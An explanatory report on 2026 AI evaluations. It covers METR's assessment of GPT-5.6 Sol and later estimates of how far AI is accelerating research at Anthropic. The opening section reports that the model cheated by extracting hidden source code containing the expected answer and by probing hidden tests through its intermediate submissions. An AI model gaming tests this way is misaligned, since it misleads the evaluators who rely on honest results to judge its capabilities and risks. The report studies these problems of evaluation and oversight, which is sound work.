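When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

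| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

If METR had set a danger level of 40 hours, a normal working week, its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, would have given a negative result, and the other two methods would have given a positive one. The standard method probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate extends to more than five working years. METR considers none of the three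 figures robust.

The suite also has too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the same problem with Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks and got an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can't solve as well as tasks it can.

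METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The judgement therefore depends on the belief that those models couldn't automate AI research either. If evaluators had underestimated the earlier models because of weak elicitation, comparing a new model with them would lead evaluators to underestimate it too.

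This is a sensible way to judge a small step forward, and METR had more information than the public did. However, METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions in response, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

### From July to November 2026

Later evidence has put the negative finding from July in doubt. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It published this alongside its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's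 early warning threshold.

Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration also rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the figures from two of the company's system cards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) is the source for the company's latest statements, which appeared one day apart.

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
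| Opus 5 system card, July | No sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | Progress at least 1.5 times as fast |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, autumn | Progress about 1.7 times as fast |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Progress about 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
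| Anthropic's share prospectus, 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic made the November determination without waiting for a model to pass a test, basing it on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

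METR's estimates are too uncertain to show whether AI alone had already doubled the pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. But METR's overall range runs from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

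The estimate could also be too high. Infobae reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees' own estimates were much higher, averaging about twelve times their normal productivity with the strongest internal model, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

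METR found that progress at Anthropic still came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A test of autonomous research could therefore have correctly shown that the models couldn't replace researchers, even though progress was already approaching twice its earlier pace.

Evaluators are responding by studying companies as well as models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let outsiders examine how much AI is speeding up their work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect real automation and suggests tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour.

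This kind of evidence is much harder for the public to check than a benchmark score. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.
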